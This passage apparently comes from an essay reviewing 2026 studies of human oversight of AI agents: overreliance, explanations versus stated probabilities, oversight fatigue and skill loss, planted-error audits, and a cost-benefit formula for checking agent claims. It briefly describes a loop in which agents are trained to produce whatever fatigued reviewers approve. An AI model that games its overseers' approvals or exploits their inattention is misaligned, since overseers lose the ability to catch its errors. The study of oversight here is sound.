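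Expertise seems to protect people from some mistakes and not others. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Participants who delegated more work completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and examine the agent's output. In the Anthropic trial, according to IT之家, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. A plausible reason is that experts can recognise an invalid calculation, but neither of two defensible measures is an error they could catch.

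### Fluent explanations and stated probabilities

If readers trust explanations too much, a plain number might serve them better. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

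The second experiment had five groups of 20 students. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The table compares the group that saw a written explanation from a language model with the group that saw the probability the model gave to each possible answer. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Wrong answers corrected (of 80) | Right answers accepted (of 120) | Accuracy |
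|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 13 (16.2%) | 101 (84.2%) | 57.0% |
| Probabilities | 30 (37.5%) | 91 (75.8%) | 60.5% |

Students with probabilities corrected 17 more wrong answers but accepted 10 fewer right ones, so their overall advantage was small. Both groups did about as well as the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

The first version of the paper reported that error recovery (how often people replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one) differed between conditions with p < 0.001, but it gave the same test result for recovery as for accuracy. The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports p = 0.055 for recovery, just short of conventional statistical significance, and no longer treats the differences as established. A gap of 13 to 30 is still worth testing in a larger study, but it doesn't yet support the claim that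 fluent explanations stop people from noticing errors.

Students also rated the probabilities as clearer than the explanations, which doesn't fit the idea that people prefer whatever misleads them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence and how much they said they relied on the AI did not depend on which type of explanation they saw, or whether they saw one at all. So explanations don't always raise confidence, although the redesigned agent interface in the previous section made people more confident about the errors they missed.

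Telling people to be more sceptical could backfire. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because right advice was three times as common, more than two-thirds of their overrides introduced a mistake. Explanations made people follow right advice more often and had no detectable effect on how often they caught wrong advice.

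Failing to adopt an AI's correct answers can be a bigger problem than being misled by its wrong ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer from the AI, while the AI talked them out of a correct answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had one. The second figure rose above 10% when several AIs gave the same wrong answer.

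### Losing the skill to oversee

These experiments lasted about an hour, but Dana may approve her agent's claims for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and it keeps asking for permission. Users who approve many harmless requests stop reading them closely. Because the agent does the work, they also practise it less and lose track of it, so they are least able to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers treat careless approvals as signs of success and train agents to produce more of what tired people approve.

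Their remedies fall into six groups. The examples here apply them to Dana's office.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Add friction at important moments | Dana picks a category before seeing the agent's choice |
| Save attention for decisions that need it | The agent files hotel bills alone and presents unusual meals together |
| Monitor the quality of oversight | The finance team plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
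| Maintain skills | Reviewers regularly process some claims without the agent |
| Limit fatigue | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Design the role well | Nobody reviews claims they would profit from, or has a quota of approvals |

Planting errors lets a team estimate how many genuine errors a reviewer misses. Suppose the team hides ten errors among 200 claims, and the reviewer catches four of them along with six genuine ones. If the genuine errors are equally hard to spot, the reviewer caught about 40% of them too, so there were about 15 and nine got through. The estimate of missed errors will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

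They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise over the course of a long plan. They also reject the idea that better explanations and records will solve the problem, because readers need judgement to use an explanation and no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session.

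Their argument is strongest on fatigue and on what decades of automation research have found about lost skills. The evidence about agents is thinner. It includes developers' complaints about tedious reviewing and a study of brain activity during essay writing, but neither shows how many errors a person catches after months of overseeing an agent. Regular practice without the agent, one of the remedies, will produce better reviewers later, but it will let some errors through now if unaided analysts make as many serious mistakes as those in the Anthropic comparison. That trade-off is sensible for expense claims, which someone can correct afterwards, but practice on anything irreversible should use old cases.

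### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Explanations have helped most when readers could check them against something in front of them. Cohen and colleagues repeated their second experiment with 80 students and questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. For these questions, students read a short argument and work out, for instance, what follows from it. The AI was again right 60% of the time. Students who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, more than the AI itself. Explanations by human experts helped much less (55.5%), and probabilities didn't help at all (47.0%).

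One reason may be that written explanations of visual puzzles take more effort to check. An explanation of an LSAT answer can point the reader to a sentence in the argument, but to check an explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes and almost solve the puzzle again. Cohen and colleagues offer a related reason, that language suits a verbal task better than a visual one. They also note that the LSAT probabilities were a poor guide because the model was often very sure of wrong answers. The two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate any one cause, so they support the point about effort but don't prove it.

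The reasoning behind it is simple. Checking is worth the time when:

time to check < P(wrong) × P(check finds the error) × time lost if the error gets through

Suppose 5% of the agent's claims are wrong, Dana finds 90% of errors when she checks, and each missed error takes her 40 minutes to fix. Checking a claim then saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 40 = 1.8 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If the agent writes "no client on the guest list" and links to the list, she can check in 20 seconds. If it writes "closest match under company policy", she has to compare the receipt, her calendar and the policy, which takes five minutes. She would be right not to check the second claim, so apparent overreliance may be a reasonable decision about how to use her time.

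The formula also supports part of the argument about eroding oversight. If the agent improves until only 1% of its claims are wrong, checking is worth only 22 seconds per claim, and Dana will stop doing it even if she is as skilled and alert as ever. If her skill also fades and she finds only half as many errors, the figure drops to 11 seconds. Making checks quicker is the one remedy that becomes more useful as agents improve, because people have little reason to do slow checks on a reliable agent.

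The person who checks a decision may also not be the one harmed if it is wrong. When a company's agent rejects Lena's invoice as a duplicate, the clerk who reviews the rejection loses almost nothing if it is wrong, while Lena loses the whole payment. Even a short check may therefore not seem worth the clerk's time. The company could send Lena the two invoices that the agent treated as duplicates, with the matching lines marked. She has a strong reason to check them, and she would see within seconds that they cover different months.
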